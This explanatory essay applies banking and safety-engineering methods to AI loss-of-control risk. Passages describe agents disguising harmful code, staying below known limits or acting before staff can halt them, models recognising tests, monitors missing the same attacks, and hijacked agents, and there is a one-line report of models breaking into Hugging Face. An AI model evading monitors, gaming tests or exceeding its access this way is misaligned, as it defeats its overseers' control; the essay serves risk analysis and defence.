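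In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve System economists writing in their own names, adapt a different banking formula. A bank calculates the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share it would fail to recover and the amount owed. For a $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss, the expected loss is $8,000. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much it could reach. The probability of at least one harmful action rises with every step, like the risk of ruin over repeated bets. At 0.1% per step, it is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, so a company that lets its agents work longer between reviews takes much more risk.

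The three factors can also rise together, which bankers call wrong-way risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that on 99 days out of 100 an agent has a 0.1% chance of leaking data, can reach 100 records and would expose 10% of them in a leak. On the other day an attacker hijacks it, and the chance of a leak rises to 50%, the records within reach to 10,000 and the share exposed to 90%. An analyst who multiplied the three averages would expect to lose about 0.13 records a day, but the true average is about 45. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, also with invented figures, attackers were present in 3% of episodes but caused 98% of the worst 1%.

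Neither VaR nor expected shortfall is a meaningful measure of extinction risk. Banks express losses in money so that they can set money aside, but nobody would be left to spend it after extinction. If the chance of extinction were 0.5%, the 99% VaR would be zero, because it ignores the worst 1% of outcomes. Expected shortfall includes those outcomes, but it would require a price for everyone's death. If that price were infinite, both expected shortfall and expected value would be infinite whether the chance of extinction was small or large.

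### Stress tests

In a stress test, a bank or its regulator works out whether the bank would survive a particular disaster, without having to estimate how likely the disaster is. In 2009 regulators tested the 19 largest US banks against a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Publishing the results helped restore confidence.

A stress test can miss risks that its scenario leaves out. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue in October. It held large amounts of debt from Greece and other struggling countries, and the test had not assumed that any European government would default.

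Banks have begun to plan for AI disasters. Mills (2026), in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, reports that the largest American banks are working out how they would protect accounts and keep operating after a large-scale attack. She also cites an economist who suggests that AI agents could cause a bank run by moving their users' savings into accounts that pay more interest. A bank could test whether it could survive such a run by calculating the effect of losing a quarter of its deposits in a day, as Silicon Valley Bank did in March 2023. An AI company could similarly test what it would do if it had to withdraw its main model overnight. Its staff would need to know which customers depend on the model, whether an older one could replace it, and whether they could do their own jobs without it.

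### A reverse stress test for loss of control

A reverse stress test starts from a ruinous outcome and works back to the events that could produce it. British regulators have required banks to do this since 2010. Nagaraj and Lee consider the method especially useful for AI agents because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) offers a suitable starting point for an AI company. It describes a state in which people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes that AI makes to a company's code, infrastructure, testing or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. Managers at a company that uses an AI coding agent for most of its engineering could suppose that it has reached this state, then ask, for each of the four lost abilities, how the company would have to be run for people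 to lose it.

| Lost ability | How the company could have lost it | Early sign to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain | Teams gave the agent new permissions for each project, and nobody kept a full list or withdrew old ones | Share of permissions that the agent has not needed for three months |
| Audit | The agent produced more changes than reviewers could read, so they approved most of them unread | Share of changes that a person has read |
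| Reverse | The agent also maintained the backups, and few engineers still knew how the system worked | Time since staff last rebuilt the system from a separate copy |
| Halt | Only a senior executive could order a stop, and stopping would have delayed a product launch | Time that staff needed to stop the agent in the last drill |

The managers then look for the decisions that led to each condition. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 changes a day and 20 reviewers can each read 25 properly, so they read 500, or a quarter of the total. If the agent's output doubles, the share falls to an eighth, even though nobody decided to review less. The company could hire more reviewers or cap the number of changes. It could also let software check routine changes and reserve its reviewers for anything that affects permissions, monitoring or backups. All of these require money or time, so the managers would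 need to set a minimum level of review before they are under deadline pressure to accept less.

The managers can do all this without knowing why an agent might misbehave, or how likely it is to, and they get a list of weaknesses they can fix now. But a reviewer may read a harmful change without noticing the harm, especially if the agent has disguised it. The exercise can measure how many changes people read, but finding out how many harmful ones they would catch requires technical research.

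### Limits and trading halts

A position limit, which caps how much of an investment a trader may hold, works only if someone other than the trader measures the position. In 1995 Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, bankrupted the British bank Barings with losses of about £830 million. He was supposed to take very little risk, but he also ran the office that recorded his trades, so he could hide his losses in a secret account.

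Exchanges also halt trading when prices fall too fast. American stock markets pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. They paused four times in March 2020. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with a pause at 5% and a full stop at 7%. Investors rushed to sell before the market closed, which pushed prices down faster, and the authorities abandoned the rule within a week.

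A company can limit how many files an agent deletes in an hour, how much it spends, how many copies of it run at once and which systems it can reach. A cap of 20 deletions an hour would have given Summer Yue plenty of time to reach her computer. Software outside the agent should enforce the limits, for the same reason that Leeson should not have kept his own records.

Deciding where to set the limits is harder. A million dollars of government bonds is the same position whoever holds it, but a more capable model can do more damage with the same permissions, so a company would have to reconsider its limits with every new model. Nagaraj and Lee recommend treating part of an agent's unused permissions as if they were already in use, since an attacker might use them. Banks do this with unused credit lines, because customers in trouble tend to draw on them. An agent working against its operators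 could also stay just below any limit it knew about, or act before anyone could halt it.

### What would count as capital?

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses first. If a bank has $100 billion of assets, $92 billion of debts and $8 billion of capital, it can lose $8 billion and still repay everyone it owes. International rules require banks to hold enough capital against their loans that, in the regulators' model, it would cover losses in all but the worst 0.1% of years. Capital is useful because it absorbs losses whatever their cause.

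Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI has no equivalent of the capital banks hold against losses, for three reasons. First, harms from AI have no common unit, since there is no agreed way to convert a leaked medical record into dollars. Second, the protections are not interchangeable. A bank can use the same dollar to cover a bad loan or a bad trade, but a company cannot use spare reviewers in place of missing backups. Third, money cannot make stolen data secret again the way it can make up for a financial loss.

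The nearest equivalent to capital is probably spare capacity, such as independent backups, an older model that the company trusts and staff who can do the work without AI. Like capital, it costs money in good times, helps after many kinds of failure, and tends to shrink when business is going well because managers see it as waste. It helps only with harm that people can recover from.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of spending on detection or recovery can bring the risk of irreversible harm below a strict enough limit. The only way to do so is to remove the agent's ability to cause the harm. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action before it happens, but often they can, for instance when a bank holds a large payment for a day. Companies should therefore identify which actions they cannot undo, and then delay them or make them impossible. However, they may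 not know everything a very capable system could do.

Banks also reduce risk by diversifying, but diversifying across thousands of agents fails if they share a model and therefore its flaws. Nagaraj and Lee add that using different models may not be enough, because agents may all make the same mistake if they rely more on each other's judgement when conditions are bad.

### An officer who can say no

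Banks usually divide responsibility for risk among "three lines". The first is the people who run the business, who are responsible for the risks they take. The second is a separate risk department, which sets limits and checks that the business stays within them. The third is internal audit, which checks the first two and reports to the board of directors. A chief risk officer heads the risk department. Aaron Brown held that post at AQR.

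American banking guidance requires "effective challenge" of the models that banks use. Nagaraj and Lee explain that the challengers need the competence to find faults, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to get the bank to act. Lehman Brothers had competent risk managers, but they didn't have enough influence. The bank had a respected chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, and a detailed system of limits. As it expanded its property investments in 2006 and 2007, senior managers exceeded the limits, raised them and moved Antoncic to another job. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008.

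An AI company could copy the way financial firms structure the risk officer's role without any new science. Its risk officer would need a separate staff and budget, direct access to test results and the power to stop a training run or a release against the chief executive's wishes. Only the board would be able to dismiss the officer or overrule a stop, and it would have to record its reasons. Pay would matter too, because an officer with a large shareholding would lose money by delaying a product.

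AI companies may find it harder than banks do to hire competent risk officers. A bank's risk officer can recalculate the value of a bond with standard methods, but an AI company's risk officer may have to judge whether a model behaved well in a test only because it recognised the test, and no standard method can settle that. An officer who cannot tell must either stop everything or trust the developers.

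### Liability

Companies can also transfer risk to others. Liability law does the reverse by making companies pay for harm whose cost their victims would otherwise bear. In principle, a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Legal liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose a company with $2 billion of assets has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and could halve that chance by spending $30 million. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $100 million, but the company's by only $10 million, because it cannot lose more than $2 billion. The company therefore has no financial reason to spend the $30 million.

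Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that commercial insurers would cover roughly $20 billion at most for one AI developer. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much themselves, while many start-ups would go bankrupt. Some of those start-ups have grown a great deal since, but even the largest companies could not pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also doubts that money is the main problem. He does not expect Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI to behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, because he thinks the race for customers matters more to them.

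In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) proposes that courts punish near misses with damages large enough to reflect the catastrophe that a company nearly caused. If one near miss in 100 would otherwise have become a $1 trillion disaster, the company would pay $10 billion for each near miss. It could then pay for its behaviour while it and its victims still exist. But the court would need to know the ratio, and there is no record from which to calculate it.

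### Insurance

An insurer takes on a company's risk for a fee. This can make the company careless, since somebody else will pay, but the insurer can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. Weil points out that American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electricity, then a dangerous new technology. Car insurers likewise pay for crash tests. Weil wants governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to inspect them closely. But Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance will probably not make companies bear the costs of the harm they do unless the law makes them liable for it.

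Insurance against hacking is a less encouraging precedent. In 2012 American officials hoped that insurers would discover which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. This did not happen, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Inspecting a large company's computers was expensive, so insurers sent questionnaires instead and mostly based their prices on a customer's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security paid about the same as before. Hackers also changed their methods, and a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar results from AI insurance because AI systems are even harder to inspect, and they favour regulation that requires companies to report harms and carry out audits.

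For now, many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI at all. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 American insurers applied this year to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer's wording excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some, including AIG, have permission to use an exclusion but say they do not plan to yet. In July, the body that writes standard American insurance policies confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, days before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

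Insurers cover some AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and a few specialist companies cover errors by chatbots and other AI products. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, much less than the lawsuits against it could cost. OpenAI's standard contracts limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so much of the remaining risk falls on the companies that use its models.

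Insurers have several reasons to be cautious. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists traditional tests of an insurable risk, including whether losses happen by chance and whether insurers can assess their likelihood and severity. CSIS emphasises that one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once, and that customers know far more than insurers do about their own use of AI. Its examples of losses involving AI range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's settlement of a copyright case, which is too wide a range for insurers to set a sensible price from the average.

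### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers facing hurricanes and earthquakes sell part of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a special company, which keeps it in safe assets. They receive high interest, but if a specified disaster occurs, some or all of their money goes towards the damage. Because the money is already set aside, nobody has to worry about whether the insurer can pay.

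AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI developers. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% a year and would want four to six times that on top of their expected losses, so developers would pay 10–14% of the sum covered each year. If five companies each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350–500 million of cover. Companies that scored better on an independent index of safety practices would pay less.

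The article argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk is higher than developers assume. It might, but investors also charge extra for risks they do not understand. They might also stay away because an AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to fall at the same time, so people could not infer the probability of a disaster from the price of the bond.

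The hardest part is defining the event that triggers a payment. AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger. A court award would establish who was responsible but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own, would allow quick payment but might not match the actual harm. A trigger based on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was to blame but would weaken each company's incentive to be careful.

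The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in 2017 to help poor countries respond to outbreaks. Payment depended on the number of deaths, the spread between countries and the time since the outbreak began, and the bonds did not pay out for Covid-19 until spring 2020, when the disease had already spread around the world. Deaths from a disease are easier to verify than the cause of a computer failure. Payout conditions for an AI incident would need evidence that outsiders can check and that neither the developer nor its AI system can alter, but most of the relevant records would be on the developer's own computers.

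### Pricing disasters that have not happened

In August 2026, Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors proposed an exercise for AI catastrophes that would collect information from insurers rather than pay for losses. It would resemble one that the US government runs for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government agreed to share the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them, and since 2017 all but the smallest insurers in the market have had to answer. Carpenter and his co-authors note that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year.

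In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers receive the exact location of the crash and use their own records to work out which customers it would affect. An AI version could describe a week in which the most widely used model gave corrupted answers. Each insurer would have to find out how many of its customers depend on that model, and few insurers know this now. They would need the same information whether the cause was an attack, a bug or a system pursuing its own goal.

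The exercise can also reveal gaps in cover. Recamara (2026), in *TRIA has never paid a claim*, reports that 88% of the insured losses the Treasury modelled for an attack on Virginia data centres fell into a category that the terrorism programme was not designed to handle. But the programme has never paid a claim, so nobody has been able to compare its estimates with the cost of a real attack. Carpenter acknowledges that AI disasters might be global and set off others, which would make them much harder to price than a single plane crash.

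The sums involved show how far insurance could go:

| Amount | What it represents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $25–50 million | The most that specialist AI insurers offer one customer | CSIS |
| $350–500 million | Possible size of the first AI catastrophe bonds | AI Frontiers |
| $14.6 billion | Insured losses from the modelled attack on Virginia data centres | Recamara |
| $20 billion | Approximate limit of commercial insurance for one company | Trout |
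| $100 billion | Annual cap on payments under the US terrorism programme | Weil |
| Over $240 billion | Losses from an imagined attack on nuclear power plants | Carpenter |
| $16 trillion | Estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States | Weil |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that private insurers could cope with losses in the low tens of billions, but that disasters such as the collapse of critical infrastructure are almost uninsurable. Governments can pay more, and Trout (2024) suggested charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk and the computing power used. No government could compensate anyone for extinction, so for that risk the fee would act as a tax that discourages risky projects and could fund safety research.

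### Verifiers paid by those they verify

Insurers, investors and governments would need somebody to judge how safe a developer is. Under one popular proposal, governments would license private "independent verification organisations" to inspect AI developers and certify those that meet safety goals. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has approved a trial with up to five of these organisations.

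The developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, and Weil both compare this to credit ratings before 2008. Banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them and could switch to another agency if they expected a poor rating. Competition therefore rewarded agencies for being lenient, although it was supposed to improve the ratings. An official inquiry later found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

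Supporters of the proposal say that governments could withdraw the licences of lenient verifiers. Weil replies that officials would need enough expertise to recognise a bad inspection, and that officials who had it would have less need for private verifiers. He prefers insurers because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. He accepts that this works only for losses they could pay. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little more at stake than a paid inspector, so he wants public oversight of the most extreme risks.

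A financial stake gives an inspector a reason to be accurate but not the means. Cyber insurers lost money when they misjudged risks, but they did not learn to inspect their customers properly. An analysis by the insurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that insurers cannot evaluate the most advanced models because developers restrict access to them and the public tests have become too easy. Governments could require access. They could also charge developers a levy and assign the inspectors, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. The inspectors would still need tests that a capable model could not recognise or cheat on.

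## What can safety engineering contribute?

Banks mostly try to make sure they can afford their losses. Engineers who design reactors and aircraft cannot rely on that, because no payment undoes a fatal accident. Before anyone depends on a system, they try to work out how it could kill people. Sometimes they calculate the odds of an accident from the failure rates of parts, and sometimes they look for ways the system could do harm even if every part worked.

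### A small fault tree

In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by combining the failure probabilities of parts and barriers. Their basic tool is the fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works back to its causes. Causes meet at an AND gate if all of them have to occur, and at an OR gate if any one of them is enough.

Suppose a company wants to know how likely its AI agent is to destroy its customer records for good. The tree has three branches, shown here with invented figures for one year:

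| Branch | Possible causes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a command to delete the records | It misreads an instruction (4%) OR an outsider hijacks it (1%) | About 5% |
| The approval step lets the command through | A reviewer approves it without reading (9%) OR someone has set up the approval software wrongly (1%) | About 10% |
| The company cannot restore the records | The backup is damaged (2%) | 2% |

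The branches meet at an AND gate, so the probability of losing the records is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02, or one in 10,000 a year.

The tree also shows where the risk comes from. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident, and this tree has four. The combination of a misread instruction, an unread approval and a damaged backup has a probability of 0.04 × 0.09 × 0.02, or 0.000072, which is more than 70% of the total. Getting reviewers to read what they approve would help far more than fixing the approval software.

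### Safeguards that fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose one hijacking in ten gives the attacker an administrator's password, which is enough to skip the approval step and erase the backup. This adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, ten times the original estimate for the whole tree. When one cause defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

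Even a small overlap in what causes barriers to fail makes it much more likely that they all fail together. If three barriers each fail independently once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that 10% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause occurs 0.1 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 1,000. The chance that all three fail at once for separate reasons is 0.009³, or less than one in a million, so the total is still about one in 1,000. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would make almost no difference, but cutting the shared part from 10% to 1% would make the accident about ten times less likely.

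In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The plant had several emergency cooling systems, but their cables ran close together, and the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The operators kept the core covered with water by using a pump meant for another purpose.

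### Why AI safeguards may share causes

Engineers call the use of several layers of protection "defence in depth". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both adopted the term. Dung and Mai point out that if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

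Dung and Mai examined whether seven techniques for making AI systems safe might fail under seven conditions. The techniques included training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. One condition was a sudden jump in capability. Another was a safety technique making a product worse or more expensive, which would tempt companies to skip it. Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses, although some differ enough to be worth combining. They did not run experiments, so their analysis suggests where weaknesses might overlap but cannot measure the overlap.

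Their argument implies that a fairly unreliable safeguard can add more protection than a good one if it fails independently of the safeguards already in place. Suppose a company's monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions. A second monitor, built on the same model, misses 2% of all dangerous actions but half of those that get past the first, so 0.5% get past both. A cruder filter that works on a different principle misses 10%, but its misses are independent of the first monitor's, so only 0.1% get past that pair.

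Monitors built on similar models are likely to miss the same attacks. They were trained on much the same text, so all of them may fail to recognize an attack that rarely appears in it. Wording that tricks one model often tricks similar models too. If the agent is a version of the same model, it may also be good at predicting what its monitors will miss.

Human reviewers are a different kind of safeguard, but they aren't fully independent of the agent either. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out that a coding agent submits its work with an explanation. A reviewer who reads the explanation may check only whether the code does what the agent claims, and miss anything else it does.

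The same study describes how all of a company's safeguards could weaken together over several months. Permissions build up, reviewers fall behind, and staff remove alarms that have never caught anything. Each decision looks reasonable, but the same pressure to work faster drives them all. A new model could have a similar effect overnight, because the company tuned its monitors to the old one. The study is based on public documents, so it shows that this could happen, not how often it does.

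### Targets and the record

American nuclear regulators use a one in 10,000 chance per reactor-year as a benchmark for core damage, which is serious damage to a reactor's fuel. The international target for new plants is one in 100,000. The world's commercial power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one in 10,000, about two reactors would have suffered core damage, but five have done so in major accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Including the partial meltdowns at some early plants would raise the count.

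Even this long record is not enough to show whether the industry meets the benchmark. If the five failures were independent, they would be strong evidence that it does not, since the benchmark rate of one in 10,000 would produce five or more only about 5% of the time. But a single tsunami caused the three at Fukushima by flooding the backup power supplies. If those three count as one accident, the total is three, and the benchmark rate would produce three or more about a third of the time. The Chernobyl reactor was also a Soviet design that no Western regulator had approved.

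The benchmark came after the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) identifies as the first to apply fault trees systematically to reactor accidents. The study combined them with event trees, which start with an event such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works or fails. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. According to its public summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a falling meteorite was.

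In 1978 reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but could not determine whether the estimates were too high or too low. They were sure that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident partly vindicated the study, which had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. The study was therefore more useful for ranking dangers than for estimating the total risk.

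Aviation regulators require that any failure that would destroy an aircraft have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this limit from past experience, when serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them, which gives a limit of one in a billion for each.

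Nobody could confirm a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by testing, since by the rule of three that would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers have to rely on analysis, which depends on assumptions about people. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after the model had made fewer than a million flights. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused new software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so it had rated the failure as less than catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion requirement did not apply.

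The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of *Challenger*, found an even weaker basis for the NASA managers' figure of one in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA had reasoned in one document that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman noted that about one in 25 earlier uncrewed rockets had failed. In 2011 NASA used probabilistic risk assessment to reassess the programme and concluded that the earliest flights had carried a risk of around one in ten.

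A stated probability can be based on evidence or on what a programme needs to go ahead, and outsiders cannot tell which from the number alone. The same is true when an AI company calls the risk from its next model very low.

### Calculating the risk from an AI system

An engineer can calculate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this does not work for a modern AI model, because nobody can divide the model into parts with separate jobs and measure how often each one fails. The model's behaviour also changes when developers retrain it, and it may fail in ways they did not foresee. The paper compares the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

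Their adaptation keeps the structure of the method but replaces measured failure rates with judgement. Assessors ask how a system's capabilities, specialised knowledge and access could each lead to harm. A system might do harm by being too good at something, such as deception, or by being bad at something people trust it to do. The assessors trace each route forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, write down their assumptions, and rate likelihood and severity in broad bands. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

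According to Touzet and colleagues, the framework calculates the likelihood of harm by multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. Broad ranges reflect the uncertainty in these estimates better than precise figures do, but modest disagreements about each probability still multiply into very large disagreements about the result.

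*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes further difficulties identified at a workshop of 22 experts. Most existing models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. Accounting for these connections takes a lot of work, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. The participants also suspected that many published estimates are lower bounds, because analysts can include only a small selection of possible scenarios.

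Jackson and colleagues still see a use for such models. Two teams might disagree greatly about how much damage to expect in a year but agree on which precaution would reduce it most. That agreement is enough for a company deciding where to spend its safety budget. But a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper limit on the risk, which a lower bound cannot provide.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) analyzes six possible catastrophes, including sudden and gradual loss of control, without quantifying them. Chin describes each by seven features, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI agent or several cause it. These features help planners select precautions. For instance, checking customers' identities helps against people who mean to do harm but not against accidents. Chin also draws a flowchart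 for an example of each catastrophe, leading from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences. Planners can use the flowchart to find steps where they could interrupt that sequence, but it doesn't show how many other sequences are possible.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In December 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the jolt of the landing legs unfolding produced a signal that the software registered as touchdown, so it shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software had all worked as specified, so checking for broken parts would not have revealed the problem.

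Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find dangers of this kind. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, what orders go out, and what information comes back. Finally, they work out how each order could be unsafe and what might cause that.

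An order can be unsafe in four ways. For an order to stop an AI coding agent, these might be:

| How the order is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The monitor raises no alarm, so the agent carries on |
| Giving it causes harm | Staff stop the agent halfway through moving a database, which leaves the data unusable |
| It comes at the wrong time | Staff stop the agent after the company has started using its harmful code |
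| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Staff restart the agent before they have found the cause |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to a typical AI company and examines why a stop order might come too late. Staff may spot the problem but have to wait for permission to act, or the warning may sit in a queue before anyone sees it. Both delays could happen even if everyone follows the procedures. The company could fix the first problem by letting whoever is on duty stop the agent and explain afterwards. It could reduce the second by not using new code until the monitor has finished checking it.

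The study also used a related method to look for gaps in what AI companies have published about their controls. It found a named role with authority to widen an agent's use before an audit, but no named role with authority to narrow it. The companies may have given someone this authority without announcing it, but outsiders cannot check.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, turned STPA into a set of prompts for people who run systems that contain AI. The prompts cover the controller's decision rules, its picture of what is happening, the sensors that inform it and the delays in between. Barrett and colleagues do not address alignment, and they consider it an open question whether the method would work for a superintelligent system. They studied only a simple arrangement with one controller, not groups of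 agents or systems that alter their own training.

Some companies may worry about the cost of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying the method to the reliability of an existing service. If Google had known from the start about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius argues that STPA can also reveal causes of AI accidents that an unstructured discussion would miss.

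STPA does not produce probabilities, so a company cannot use it to decide which of 50 dangers to address first. Two teams may also map the same company differently and find different problems. STPA is more seriously limited if an AI system deceives the people who watch it. An analyst can easily list "the monitor receives false information" as a danger, but would need some way of examining the model to find out whether it is happening.

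### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators began to require one from every offshore oil and gas operator after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to book appointments. Its main claim might be that the agent will not reveal patients' medical information to outsiders. It could support this with narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

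- The agent can read only names and appointment times. The evidence is a list of its permissions and a record of failed attempts to open other files.
- A filter checks every message before it leaves the hospital. The evidence is the filter's results on 10,000 test messages.
- Staff can disconnect the agent within a minute. The evidence is a series of unannounced drills.

A reviewer would look for "defeaters", facts that would undermine the argument. In this case, the clinic named in an appointment could reveal that a patient has cancer, even if the agent never opens a medical file.

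An argument that depends on many claims is weaker than it looks. Someone who is 95% confident in each of ten independent claims can be only about 60% confident in a conclusion that needs all of them to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they would need to be about 99.5% confident in each claim.

Leveson objects that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports them. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. Leveson thinks the writers of safety cases should try to show that the system is unsafe.

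Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case often replaces an untestable claim with a similar, testable one. A developer cannot test whether a model would ever sabotage its operators, so it might argue that the model committed no sabotage in 1,000 realistic trials. The argument then depends on whether the model took the trials for real work. A safety case helps reviewers see this dependence, but it does not supply the missing evidence.

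### Requirements that ignore the odds

Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of likelihood with fixed requirements. For example, an airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Nuclear regulators specify certain severe accidents in advance, and operators must show that their plants would withstand each of them even if some safety equipment also failed.

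The US Navy has the strictest standard of evidence. It set up the SUBSAFE programme after the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The programme aims to keep hulls watertight and ensure that submarines can recover from flooding. Inspectors accept only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing, so an estimated probability does not count towards certification. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

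Touzet and colleagues want AI to have similar guarantees against the worst outcomes, but do not think anyone can provide them yet. A nuclear regulator can choose a short list of accidents because engineers understand the physics of a reactor. Nobody can list every possible accident for a general-purpose AI model, because people may use it for almost anything. The model may also find a way around a rule that seemed to have no loopholes, and nobody can safely stage a catastrophic loss of control to test the protections.

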